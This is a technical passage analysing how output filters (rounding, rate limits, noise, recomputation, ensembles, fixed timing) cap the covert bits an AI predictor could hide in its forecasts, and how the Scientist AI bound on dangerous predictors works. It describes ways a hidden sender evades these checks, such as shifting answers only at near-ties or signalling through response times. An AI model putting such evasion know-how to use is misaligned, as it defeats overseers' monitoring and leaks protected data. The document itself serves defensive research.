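Rounding to evenly spaced values works badly for probabilities near 0 and 1. Suppose a treatment has a 0.4% chance of killing one patient and a 0.1% chance of killing another. Rounded to whole percentages, both risks become 0, although one is four times the other. Rounding 0.4% to 0 worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.004², or 0.000016. Under log-loss, however, a forecast of 0 gets an infinite penalty if either patient dies.

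A filter can avoid this by rounding the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of the probability. A log-odds of 0 means a probability of 0.5, and each step up multiplies the odds by the same factor. A grid from −7 to 7 in steps of 0.5 has 29 values, which allows 4.86 bits. It covers probabilities from about 0.0009, or 1 in 1,100, to 0.9991. The two patients' risks become 0.41% and 0.09%, so the doctor can still tell them apart.

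Within the grid's range, rounding changes the odds by at most about 28% (a factor of e^0.25). The grid is coarser than whole percentages in the middle of the scale, where the values next to 0.5 are 0.38 and 0.62. The hospital's 0.70 becomes 0.73, which adds about 0.001 to its expected Brier score. Extending the grid to cover much rarer events takes few extra bits. A range from −14 to 14 reaches probabilities below one in a million with 57 values, or 5.83 bits.

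### Evidence from human forecasters

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when rounded. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made in a geopolitical forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015, on 380 questions about topics such as elections and nuclear tests. They sorted the forecasts into ranges, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its range, and recalculated the Brier scores.

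The table shows the average percentage by which this worsened the scores. "Superforecasters" were the most accurate 2% of participants each year.

| Ranges | Ceiling (bits) | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, narrow near 0 and 1 | 2.81 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven of equal width | 2.81 | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three of equal width | 1.58 | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two of equal width | 1 | 31.4% | 562.0% |

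The seven uneven ranges come from official guidelines for US intelligence analysts. The lowest range covers chances of 5% or less and the highest covers 95% or more, while the ranges for "likely" and "unlikely" are wide. Seven uneven ranges allow as many bits as seven equal ones, but superforecasters lost much less accuracy with the uneven ones. With equal ranges, superforecasters' scores worsened by 85.8% for forecasts in the lowest and highest ranges, compared with 1.8% in the middle one.

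The large percentages partly reflect how Friedman and colleagues averaged them. A forecast of 2% for an event that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.0004. Rounding with seven equal ranges changes the forecast to 7.1% and raises the score to 0.0051. That is almost thirteen times as high, but the absolute loss is tiny. Across questions, the median loss for superforecasters was 10.2% with equal ranges and 1.7% with the official ones.

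Rounding reduced accuracy most for the best forecasters. Friedman and colleagues estimated the smallest number of equal ranges that each person could use without a detectable loss of accuracy. For superforecasters the average was 11.3, or about 3.5 bits. This number partly depends on how many forecasts a person made, because small losses are easier to detect with more data. About three quarters of the forecasts in the tournament were also already multiples of 5%. A more accurate predictor would probably lose more from the same rounding, so designers would have to measure the loss on its own forecasts.

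### Limiting how often an answer can change

A plain rate limit reduces hidden and useful information by the same proportion. If the hospital's predictor makes 100 forecasts a day in whole percentages, it can send at most 666 bits a day. Halving the number of forecasts halves that maximum but leaves half the patients without a forecast.

In some settings, a system can accept every question but rarely release a new number. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents such a rule for machine learning competitions. Contestants can submit as many entries as they like, but the leaderboard shows a new score only if an entry beats their previous best by at least a set margin, η. Otherwise, they see the old score again. New scores are rounded to a multiple of η.

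If scores are error rates between 0 and 1, the best score can fall by η only about 1/η times. Someone who wanted to record the full history of the leaderboard would therefore need to note only when each improvement happened and what the new score was. Blum and Hardt show that the whole history of t submissions fits in

(1/η + 2) × log₂(4t/η) bits.

With a margin of 0.01, a thousand submissions can reveal at most about 1,900 bits, compared with 6,660 if the leaderboard showed every score rounded to 0.01. For a million submissions, the limits are about 2,900 bits and 6.7 million bits. The rule has no advantage in this calculation for fewer than about 255 submissions.

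Blum and Hardt tested the rule against a simple attack. The attacker submits random yes/no labels, keeps every submission that gets more than half the labels right, and combines these by majority vote. Each kept submission agrees with the secret labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The attack uses only one bit from each score, namely whether it is above one half.

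In the experiment, the leaderboard scored submissions on 4,000 of the 12,000 labels. When it showed every score, rounded to five decimals as on Kaggle, the combined submission scored better and better on the leaderboard but remained no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. The proof behind the attack covers rounding steps as large as 1/√4,000, or about 0.016, so rounding to two decimals would not reliably have stopped it. The Ladder rule allowed only a small bias, because each new best score makes the next improvement harder to get by luck.

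Blum and Hardt point out that the frequency of new scores matters more than their precision. Releasing a score to the nearest 1/4,000 instead of the nearest 1/√4,000 only doubles the bits in that score, from about 6 to 12. In a replay of 1,785 entries from a Kaggle contest, the rule produced almost the same rankings as the ordinary leaderboard, but contestants got no feedback on entries that failed to improve.

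The rule assumes each contestant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of labels needed to keep the leaderboard accurate grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A filter that limits each user's answers has the same weakness if one reader can open several accounts or buy answers from other users.

A predictor can't follow the Ladder rule exactly, because it has to answer new questions and its forecasts can go up as well as down. But a filter could limit changes to a forecast that people consult repeatedly. Suppose the hospital sees one patient's risk every day for 30 days, in steps of 0.1. With no limit on changes, each forecast can take any of 11 values, which allows 104 bits over the 30 days. If the filter permits at most three changes after the first day, there are about 41 million possible histories, which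 allow 25.3 bits. This total counts the timing of the changes as well as the new values. However, a sender could use up the three changes early, and the filter would then block a genuine warning later.

### Adding noise to a probability

Noise limits a message according to how large the sender's shifts are compared with the noise. For bell-shaped noise, Shannon's formula gives a capacity of at most

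½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits per answer,

where S is the variance of the shifts and N is the variance of the noise.

Suppose the filter adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, so N is 0.0004. The sender who spreads its shifts evenly over 21 values within 0.01 of the honest answer has an S of 0.0000367. The formula then gives ½ log₂(1.092), or about 0.06 bits. This is down from 4.39 bits without the noise, which makes most of the 21 values indistinguishable.

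That sender can adapt by giving up the fine distinctions and always shifting by the full 0.01, up or down. This raises S to 0.0001 and the limit to 0.16 bits.

A sender that doesn't keep its forecasts plausible can send far more bits. Numbers between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, which gives a limit of about 4.6 bits with the same noise.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Brier cost | Most bits with shifts of up to 0.01 | Most bits using the whole range |
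|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.000025 | 1.16 | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.50 | 5.6 |
| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.16 | 4.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.03 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 2.3 |

The last column overstates how much the sender can send, because a variance of 0.25 requires every answer to be 0 or 1, and a choice between those carries only 1 bit. With noise of 0.02, a sender that spread its answers evenly between 0 and 1 would send about 3.6 bits per answer. Its forecasts would be worthless, though, and ordinary accuracy checks would soon reveal that.

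Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 reduces accuracy as much as rounding to steps of about 0.07. With that rounding, a sender limited to shifts of 0.01 can send at most 0.29 bits per answer, compared with 0.16 under the noise, so the two defences are similarly effective for the same loss of accuracy. A filter can also add noise and then round the result. Rounding to 0.1 caps every answer at 3.46 bits even if the sender abandons accuracy, while the noise blurs small shifts near the rounding boundaries.

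Adding noise directly to probabilities overwhelms forecasts of rare events, since an error of two percentage points can turn a 0.1% risk into about 2%. A filter for such forecasts should add the noise to the log-odds instead. If the filter draws fresh noise each time, a reader can repeat a question and average the noise out, so the filter needs to store the noise it used for each question and reuse it.

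### Randomised response

When the predictor chooses from a list of M options, the filter can pass on its answer with probability p and otherwise substitute one of the other options at random. Each of the others then appears with probability q = (1 − p)/(M − 1).

The capacity follows from the definition of mutual information. Whatever option the sender picks, the reader faces the same uncertainty about what the filter will do, which is

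H = −p log₂ p − (M − 1) q log₂ q.

The entropy of the filter's output is at most log₂ M, which it reaches when the sender uses all the options equally often. The capacity is therefore log₂ M − H.

Privacy researchers usually describe the noise with a number ε, defined by p/q = e^ε. No output is more than e^ε times as likely under one true answer as under another, which limits how much a reader can learn from any single output. At ε = 3 the ratio is about 20, so with five options p is 20.09/(20.09 + 4) = 0.834 and q is 0.0415. H is 0.218 + 0.762 = 0.98 bits, and the capacity is 2.32 − 0.98 = 1.34 bits.

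The filter removes about 42% of the ceiling by giving a wrong answer 17% of the time. This reduces accuracy more than rounding a probability does, because rounding removes late digits that carry little useful information. A fixed-choice answer has no such digits, so the noise damages the honest answer as much as the hidden one. To cut a yes/no answer from 1 bit to 0.01 bits, the filter would have to pass on the predictor's answer only 56% of the time, which would make even a perfect predictor almost useless for individual decisions.

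The noise damages averages over many people less, because anyone who knows p and q can correct for it. With five options and ε = 3, if 10% of the filter's outputs are a particular option, the best estimate of that option's true share is (0.10 − 0.0415)/(0.834 − 0.0415), or 7.4%. The noise makes such estimates about 1.6 times as variable.

### A classifier that combines the defences

*Privacy-Friendly Cohort Determination* (Tiwari, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines coarse answers, noise and a rate limit in a design for online advertising. A model inside a visitor's browser predicts four labels: the visitor's employer size, industry, job function and seniority. Advertisers receive only these labels.

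The company that supplies the model may update it weekly, and the design assumes an update could be malicious. The model therefore runs in a sealed part of the browser with no network access. It can send output only to a small program called the bridge, which checks that each label is on a fixed list, applies randomised response, and releases the result at most once per website per week. The code outside this sealed part is a few hundred lines long and rarely changes, so website owners can review it and block any altered version.

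Tiwari and colleagues prove that the bridge limits even a hostile model to the sum of the four labels' capacities. The figures below are for ε = 3.

| Label | Options | Ceiling without noise (bits) | Chance that the label survives | Capacity with noise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer size | 4 | 2.00 | 87% | 1.24 |
| Seniority | 5 | 2.32 | 83% | 1.34 |
| Job function | 10 | 3.32 | 69% | 1.45 |
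| Industry | 20 | 4.32 | 51% | 1.26 |
| All four | 4,000 combinations | 11.97 | 26% | 5.3 |

The seniority row is the five-option example above. The total of 5.3 bits a week is less than half the ceiling without noise, but all four labels come through unchanged only about a quarter of the time. At ε = 2, the total falls to about 2.4 bits, and the industry label is right 28% of the time. These percentages assume that the model guessed correctly, and the team has not yet tested how accurately it guesses. The team found no published evidence that anyone can predict seniority from a visitor's device and network.

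An honest but inaccurate model leaks less than the ceiling. If it identifies seniority correctly 60% of the time and its errors follow no pattern, a label carries about 0.55 bits about the visitor's true seniority before the noise and 0.36 bits after it. But a reader could still recover the true seniority from a model that was wrong every time, if it always swapped the same labels and the reader knew the pattern.

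### Stored noise and changing labels

The bridge stores its noise so that a reader can't remove it by averaging. On a given website, the same true label always produces the same output, so if the bridge reports a manager as a director once, it will keep doing so.

This works when the label stays the same, as a person's seniority usually does. But a hostile model can change its label from week to week, for example by sending the five seniority levels in a fixed order over five weeks. A reader who knows the order can then see what the bridge turns each level into. The stored noise has a 40% chance of leaving all five levels unchanged, in which case the seniority label can carry the full 2.32 bits in every later week, instead of 1.34.

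The limit of 5.3 bits therefore holds for a single release, but n weeks can leak more than n times as much. The privacy guarantee that Tiwari and colleagues prove for stored noise allows for label changes by counting each distinct label separately. Their estimate that an 18-bit browser fingerprint would take more than three weeks to leak from one website depends on the label staying constant. With fresh noise every week, the total limit would be the sum of the weekly limits, but readers could average the noise away when a label doesn't change. A filter could avoid both problems by keeping the label fixed for as long as it stores the noise, but it would miss real changes such as a promotion.

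### When noise makes someone stand out

A low bit count doesn't always protect the person described. For example, an advertiser may already know a visitor's employer from their network address. If the visitor is then labeled "executive" and nobody else at the firm gets that label, it singles them out.

Tiwari and colleagues simulated this for 150,000 employees, using job function and seniority. With no labels, 3.7% of employees were identifiable, because each was the only person in their firm. Accurate labels raised the share to 16.3%. The team then withheld a label when too few colleagues would share it and added noise to the rest. This left 4.5% identifiable, because the noise sometimes gave a person a label that no colleague had.

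Observers could also tell from a label withheld in this way that the person was unusual. In the final design, the allowed labels depend on the employer's size and type, not on the individual's own label, and the bridge draws random replacements only from those allowed labels. This change brought the figure back to 3.7%. Likewise, whether a predictor's output filter withholds an answer should not depend on the secret it is protecting.

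### Government limits on covert channels

*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US Defense Department's 1985 standard for trusted computers, called a covert channel's capacity high if it exceeded 100 bits a second, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It called less than 1 bit a second acceptable in most settings. It also recommended that systems be able to record the use of any channel that might carry more than 0.1 bits a second.

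Most predictors would easily meet these limits. The hospital's predictor makes 100 forecasts a day with three decimals, so it can send at most about 0.012 bits a second. Even if it gave its forecasts as 64-bit floats, it would stay below the level that called for an audit. A service that made a million forecasts a day in whole percentages could send up to 77 bits a second, though perhaps no single reader would see them all.

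The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) acknowledges that no specific policy justified the limits of 0.1 and 1 bit a second. The limits reflected a judgement that stricter ones might slow computers down and that 1 bit a second was tolerable in most places. The guide argues that the right limit depends on what the system protects.

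One of the guide's two example systems processes up to 10,000 satellite images of crops, each about 2.1 million bits. A covert channel of 10,000 bits a second would take about 200 seconds to leak one image, so it could leak at most 18 in an hour, less than 0.2% of the total. The guide treats this rate as acceptable, partly because an audit would probably detect the channel's use. The other system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for about eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits a second could leak a key in under 11 minutes, so the guide suggests a limit of about 0.002 bits a second, five million times lower than the rate it accepts for the images.

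At 4.39 hidden bits each, 15 of the hospital's forecasts could also carry a key of that size. Sending them would take about three and a half hours at the hospital's usual rate. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, argue that many applications shouldn't tolerate any such leak, even through low-capacity channels.

The National Computer Security Center also describes ways to slow a channel without slowing everyone's work. One is to add delays only where legitimate programs rarely encounter them, such as in the error messages that appear when a resource runs out. An output filter could similarly delay answers to repeated or reworded questions about the same patient, while releasing answers to new questions at once. A second way is to record suspicious use and investigate it later. But a sender can encrypt the message, so investigators may learn from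 the records that someone used a channel but not what they leaked.

### Response times

All these calculations cover the content of an answer and ignore when it arrives. In a timing channel, as the 1985 guideline defines it, one program signals to another by changing how it uses the system, which changes the response time the other program observes. A predictor could do this by working longer on some questions than on others.

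Suppose a user can measure response times to a tenth of a second, and the sender can delay an answer by anything from 0 to 3.1 seconds. That gives 32 distinguishable delays, or 5 bits per answer, so a yes/no answer meant to carry 1 bit could carry 6. Rounding the answer or adding noise to it doesn't reduce the 5 bits carried by the delay.

A predictor that runs the same fixed calculation for every question has little control over its timing, but a system that generates a varying number of intermediate statements or calls other models has much more. In the sealed browser design, the model can also vary how long it takes. Tiwari and colleagues leave timing out of their ceiling. They argue that it can reach an outsider only with the help of code that has network access, and that the bridge is the only such code the model can reach.

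Computer engineers have tried several remedies, including "fuzzy time", which randomises the clock that programs see so that they can't measure short delays accurately. The National Computer Security Center reports that this slowed one system by only 5% to 6%. It works when the reader is a program on the same machine, but a person outside can measure the delays with their own clock.

Kang and Moskowitz's *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* describes a device, the Pump, that sits between a less secret system that sends messages and a more secret one that receives them. The sender needs acknowledgements to know that its messages arrived, but the receiver could leak secrets through the timing of those acknowledgements. The Pump controls when they go back, which limits the capacity of the timing channel without changing the average delay.

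A filter in front of a predictor can release every answer at a fixed time, such as exactly five seconds after the question or in a batch at the end of the day. The timing then carries no message as long as every answer is ready, but quick answers have to wait as long as slow ones. If an answer is late, the filter can wait for it, which reopens the timing channel, or send "no answer" at the deadline. A sender could stall on purpose to trigger "no answer", so it adds one more possible value, like any other abstention.

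## Can the predictor's freedom to choose its answer be removed?

Rounding and noise reduce the number of distinguishable answers a predictor can send, and a more thorough approach would reduce it to one. If a question has a single correct answer that trusted code can recompute, the code can reject every other answer. The predictor can then hide log₂ 1 = 0 bits in its answer, though anyone who reads the answer still learns whatever the correct answer reveals.

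A few forecasts meet this standard, such as the chance of drawing a low-numbered ball from an urn, which is a fraction that anyone can check. The Scientist AI's target, the Bayesian posterior, is also unique, but nobody can compute it exactly for a question about a real patient. An auditor may know only that the correct answer lies within 0.05 of some estimate. At three decimals, that leaves 101 acceptable values, or 6.66 bits. Halving the uncertainty removes only about one bit, so the auditor would need to know the answer to within about 0.0005 to leave the predictor a single acceptable value.

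When forecasts are self-fulfilling, even a perfect predictor can choose among several correct answers. Bengio and colleagues describe a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. Its chance of moving right equals the published forecast when that forecast is between 0.25 and 0.75, so any forecast in this range is correct once published. At three decimals there are 501 such forecasts, enough to send 8.97 bits. In the Scientist AI design, the scaffold chooses among them by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as taking the one with the lowest predicted harm. If the rule always leads to a single forecast, the predictor can no longer send those bits through its choice of forecast.

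### Recomputing the answer

A network with fixed weights should return the same number whenever it runs on the same query with the same random seed, the value that determines a program's random draws. A second, trusted machine can therefore rerun the query and compare the results. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) developed this check for language models, to stop an attacker who controls a company's server from smuggling out the model's weights in ordinary replies. A secure log records every query, reply and seed, and the trusted machine reruns a random sample.

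The sample of answers the machine checks has to stay secret, because a sender who knew it could alter only the other answers. If the machine picks 1% of answers at random, it has a 63% chance of checking at least one of 100 altered answers.

Reruns don't always match, because chips may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. In a language model, this can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. *DiFR* (2025) uses a statistical test to check whether numerical noise alone explains the differences. Rinberg and colleagues estimate how likely each token was under the recorded seed and flag the improbable ones. For one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, this left an attacker less than 0.5% of the original capacity. By their estimate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one day.

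Small secrets are harder to protect. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested four models and found at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of honest replies, depending on the model. Their detector therefore collects evidence over many replies. It starts with a score of 1, raises it when a reply contains a mismatch that numerical noise would rarely cause, lowers it otherwise, and triggers an alarm if the score reaches 200. Honest replies don't raise the score on average, so the chance of ever triggering a false alarm stays below 1%, provided the queries and software remain similar to those used to set up the detector.

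The detector needed a median of 6 to 14 replies to catch senders that didn't know the seed. A sender that knew the seed could confine its changes to near-ties, where mismatches also occur without a hidden message. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, such a sender hid 0.03 bits per token and escaped detection in every simulated run of 250 replies. At roughly 280 tokens per reply, it could leak a 64-bit encryption key in about eight replies.

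A sender has a harder time hiding a message when the predictor returns one rounded number. Suppose numerical noise moves an answer by up to one millionth, and the output filter rounds it to three decimals. Only about 0.2% of answers lie close enough to a rounding boundary for a rerun to give a different result. A sender that hides its message only in such mismatches can therefore send at most 0.002 bits per answer.

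If the predictor averages random samples, trusted code must also choose the seed. Otherwise, the predictor can try different seeds until one produces the last digit it wants, which takes about ten tries. Rerunning the calculation with that seed will always give the same answer, so it won't reveal the manipulation.

A more serious weakness is that a rerun shows only that the answer came from the network, not whether the network is using it to send a message. If the code table is in the weights, the trusted machine will return 0.703 too. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not defend against a model whose intended behaviour is to reveal its own weights. Recomputing answers can therefore stop a sender in the server's software, but not one in the predictor itself.

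### Taking the median of several predictors

The filter could instead put each question to three independently trained predictors and release the median answer. If only one of them contains a sender, the median always lies between the two honest answers. If those are 0.68 and 0.72, the sender can still move the median to any value from 0.68 to 0.72, inclusive. That gives it 41 values at three decimals, or 5.4 bits, and five values at whole percentages, or 2.3 bits.

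Adding predictors narrows the gap. If honest answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, two answers differ by about 0.023 on average, while the middle two of ten differ by about 0.005. With rounding to whole percentages, the sender would then have a choice in only about half the answers. It also has to pick its number without seeing the others, so some of its signals will get lost.

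The method fails if most of the predictors share the code, because when two of the three return the same altered number, that number is the median. Copies of one predictor would always fail this way. Separately trained predictors could also fail if someone had tampered with data they all learned from, or if they started from the same weights. In experiments by Cloud and colleagues, hidden traits passed more easily between models that started from the same weights.

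Breckenridge and colleagues suggest combining several models for a different purpose, which is to stop shoppers from inflating their expertise scores with a few strategic purchases. Those purchases would then have to work against every model at once.

### Withholding inputs

A predictor can't reveal a fact about a patient if neither the query nor its weights contain any information about that fact. Breckenridge and colleagues call removing irrelevant fields from the input "the most reliable defense" against leaking them. In their experiment, the model didn't need a shopper's gender to judge the shopper's knowledge of electronics, so trusted code could have deleted the gender field first. If nothing else in the input points to the deleted fact, the protection holds no matter how many answers the predictor gives.

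Often, however, the remaining inputs still reveal something about the deleted fact. Suppose half of all patients take a certain drug. The software deletes the drug from each file, but an ideal guesser can still use the other entries to be 80% sure whether the patient takes it. The file then contains 0.28 bits of information about whether the patient takes the drug. A sender can reveal all 0.28 bits, but no number of answers based on that file can reveal more. This limit follows from the data-processing inequality, which holds that no calculation on data can increase the information the data contains about something else.

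The forecast may also need the sensitive facts. The hospital's predictor, for example, would be less accurate if it couldn't see a patient's diagnosis. Withholding inputs doesn't remove secrets stored in the weights. Trusted code can make those secrets harder to send by deleting case numbers and timestamps, which a predictor without memory could use to work out which part of its message to send next.

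### Standardising and re-randomising the output

An answer can vary in ways that don't change its meaning. If a predictor can choose the order in which it lists the probabilities of ten options, the order alone can carry log₂(10!) = 21.8 bits. Trusted code can remove all of these bits without reducing accuracy by sorting the options alphabetically. It can also write every number in the same format, and calculate the chance that a patient won't return from the chance that they will, instead of taking both from the predictor.

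Network security uses the same approach. Internet packets have header fields whose exact values often don't matter to the recipient, so a program on the network can overwrite them with standard ones. The guiding principle, called "minimal requisite fidelity", is to keep the detail that legitimate users need and destroy the rest. For a doctor who treats 0.70 and 0.703 alike, the predictor's probabilities would be rounded to at most two decimals.

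Re-randomising replaces a sender's random choices with trusted ones. Simmons found that signers could hide messages in digital signatures because they were free to pick a random number. In a subliminal-free protocol, an inspector helps generate that number, so the signer can't decide it alone.

Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz (2014) developed a more general defence in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls*. A reverse firewall is a device that sits outside a machine someone may have tampered with and cleans the machine's outgoing messages. For example, some encryption schemes combine a message with a random number r. The firewall can change r to r + s, where s is its own random number, without knowing the key or the message. The recipient can still decrypt the message. Because r + s is random whatever r the machine chose, the machine can't use r to send information to an eavesdropper.

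Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz also showed how to convert any cryptographic protocol into one with a firewall that stops a tampered machine from leaking information to an eavesdropper. Dodis, Magri and colleagues (2025) applied reverse firewalls to secure messaging in *Guarding the Signal*. Chakraborty, Dziembowski and Nielsen write in *Reverse Firewalls for Actively Secure MPCs* that such work usually assumes the tampered machine still does its official job correctly.

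The example works because the firewall can change the random part of an encrypted message without changing what the message decrypts to. A forecast has no separate random part. The last digit of 0.703 might be real precision or part of a hidden message, and a filter can't remove the hidden message without also losing any real precision. The filter, rather than the predictor, could toss the coin that rounds an estimate of 0.705 to 0.70 or 0.71. But a predictor that can shift its estimate by 0.005 can still choose the result by reporting exactly 0.700 or 0.710.

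### Training that gives no reason to send

A predictor that contains no sender needs none of these defences. Breckenridge and colleagues cite earlier research in which further training on clean data tended to erase planted codes, and tools for examining a network's internals could detect them. Bengio and colleagues go further, arguing that a dangerous predictor is very unlikely to arise with the right kind of training.

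Their central requirement is consequence-invariant training. The training process must not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor for the effects its answers would have once people receive them. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, measures only how far its answers are from the posterior. The predictor can still learn to forecast the consequences of its own answers.

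Bengio (2025) gave two conditions for such training in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. The system must not interact with the outside world while it trains, and the objective must not reward it for reducing errors it expects to make after release. Otherwise, it might gain by influencing engineers to give it more computing power, for example.

The formal definition uses relabellings of futures that leave the past and every prior probability unchanged, such as swapping left and right in the marker example. Training must treat a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. If swapping left and right leaves the predictor itself unchanged, it can't steer the marker from both sides toward a target to the right of the starting point, because any pull toward that target comes with an equal pull toward its mirror image on the left. It could still steer the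 marker toward the starting point, which is its own mirror image.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

The argument covers harms that require many coordinated errors. The designers first specify a harm. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the odds of that harm by more than a set factor, compared with never answering.

Bengio and colleagues then sort all possible predictors into bands with similar loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are still random, before training. C_bad is the most by which training can multiply the dangerous share of any band. The theorem states that, at every step of training,

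chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

For example, if at most one predictor in a trillion is dangerous in any band at the start, and training multiplies that share by at most a million, then the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. This is because the dangerous share of every band after training is at most the product of these two limits, C_bad × R_shell, so the overall share can't be higher. But if training could multiply the share by a trillion, the limit would be 1, which holds for any probability.

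Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because coordinated errors rarely happen by chance. In the talk, Bengio compared this to the board game Go. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs about 100 good moves to win, random play wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. In the paper's example, the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

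The paper offers this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the intuition depends heavily on that assumption, and a network computes all its answers from the same weights, so a single internal rule can alter thousands of them. The chance that 1,000 random digits spell out a particular 1,000-bit message is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but a network could produce such a message by following one simple rule, such as "make the last digit odd if the file mentions the drug".

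According to the paper's appendix, dangerous predictors could be much less rare if the harmful errors barely affect the loss. Small hidden messages are errors of this kind, because a slight shift in a forecast hardly changes its score.

| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved within the paper's model |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, given a finite C_bad |
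| R_shell is small | Argued, with a bound that rests on further assumptions |
| C_bad is small | Argued, with a bound that rests on further assumptions |
| Answers from the exact posterior are safe behind the guardrail | Assumed, and needs checking for each harm and use |
| The training process is consequence-invariant | Required of the design, but hard to confirm from behaviour |

Nobody can calculate C_bad or R_shell directly. In the most accurate bands, R_shell describes networks with random weights that happen to forecast about as well as trained ones, and these are far too rare to find by sampling. Testers could show that R_shell is large by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but finding none wouldn't prove that it is small.

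### Does rarity survive training?

Almost no network with random weights forecasts well, yet training reliably finds ones that do. Training might also happen to favour networks with an inner optimiser, a process that learned to pursue its own goal.

Bengio and colleagues reply that training finds accurate predictors because the loss rewards accuracy, not danger. Because C_bad compares only predictors with similar losses, a general gain in accuracy doesn't increase it. To raise C_bad, training would have to favour dangerous predictors over equally accurate safe ones, and without a signal from consequences it could do so only through an accidental correlation. For instance, dangerous predictors might have unusual gradients, the quantities training uses to adjust the weights.

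The appendix turns this reply into a formula. Within one band, the dangerous share after training is at most

exp(K + K₀ + ln N − dΨ).

K measures how strongly the features that training responds to could single out dangerous predictors, and K₀ measures how strongly the random starting weights are already biased towards them. N is the number of distinct patterns of error that could cause the harm. The last term, dΨ, measures how rare each pattern is, where d is roughly the number of questions the predictor can answer, which is astronomically large. Bengio and colleagues expect the other terms to depend mainly on the much smaller number of errors the harm requires, so dΨ should dominate.

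This expectation has not been proved. The paper proposes testing it by checking whether gradients and similar features can predict which of several equally accurate predictors have a stand-in for a dangerous trait. Subliminal learning is a reason for caution, because the student in the digit experiment gained a skill that its training never rewarded. The teacher already had the skill, so the experiment doesn't show that training creates dangerous traits from nothing. But a later Scientist AI may learn from records of an earlier one's answers.

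A weaker result requires no assumption about C_bad, so it applies even if C_bad is not small. As computing power grows, the predictor's answers approach the posterior, and using the predictor behind the guardrail becomes as safe as using the posterior itself. However, this holds only in the limit, which no real training run reaches.

### What the argument leaves out

The safety argument covers only goals that arise within the predictor. It excludes honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and data chosen to steer the result, so it doesn't cover an engineer who plants a code. It also gives little protection against harms that one answer can cause. Dangerous predictors are rare because they need thousands of coordinated errors, but a single digit can reveal that a patient takes a certain drug.

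Bengio and colleagues don't fully rule out a hidden optimiser in the weights. Such an optimiser would have to either show up in the Explainer's plain-language statements or produce a sustained pattern of coordinated errors, which is rare according to the bound. But they concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't put into words. The statements are also a weak check on small shifts in probability, because an explanation that supports 0.700 will usually support 0.703 equally well.

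The theorem applies to a single predictor, and the paper leaves open whether its guarantee extends to several that interact. If each of ten predictors has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous on its own, the chance that any of them is dangerous on its own is at most one in 100,000. As with the low-bandwidth oracles, predictors that are each safe alone may be dangerous together, and this bound doesn't cover that risk.

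## How few bits are few enough?

Even if training, rounding and noise leave a sender only a few bits per answer, designers still need to know how much harm those bits can do. One approach is to compare the sender with a device that picks answers at random. If random answers almost never lead to a particular harm, a sender choosing from a short list of answers can't make that harm much more likely.

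Suppose an answer of b bits can take M = 2^b values, and let h(a) be the chance that releasing answer a leads to the harm. A uniformly random answer leads to it with probability

q = (1/M) Σ h(a),

where the sum runs over all M answers. The sum is therefore Mq. None of its terms is negative, so even the largest can't exceed the total. The best-chosen answer leads to the harm with probability at most

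2^b × q.

If b is 10 and q is 10⁻⁹, this selection bound is 1,024 × 10⁻⁹, or about one in a million. A sender reaches it only if all the danger comes from a single answer. The bound still holds if the sender sees the patient's file first and picks a different answer each time, because in every situation the harm from the worst answer is at most the sum of the harms from all the answers.

Each bit the output filter removes halves the bound, but each extra answer raises it. Three 10-bit answers have about a billion possible combinations, so if a random set of three causes the harm with probability 10⁻⁹, the bound is about 1 and rules nothing out.

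The bound is also useless when one allowed answer is harmful in itself. If one answer in 1,024 is certain to cause the harm, q is at least 1/1,024, and multiplying by 1,024 gives a bound of at least 1. If a yes/no answer decides whether a patient receives a drug that would kill them, q is 1/2, and multiplying by 2 gives a bound of 1.

Designers can rarely show by testing that q is tiny. If N random answers cause no harm, they can be 95% confident only that q is below about 3/N. Showing that a 10-bit answer is safe to one in a million would take about three billion harmless trials. Instead, they need an argument about how the harm would happen. Such an argument is easy to make for a random 64-bit encryption key, because a blind guess succeeds with probability 2⁻⁶⁴. Ten leaked bits raise that to at most 2⁻⁵⁴, the same limit Smith proved for guessing a secret.

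### Short answers and misled analysts

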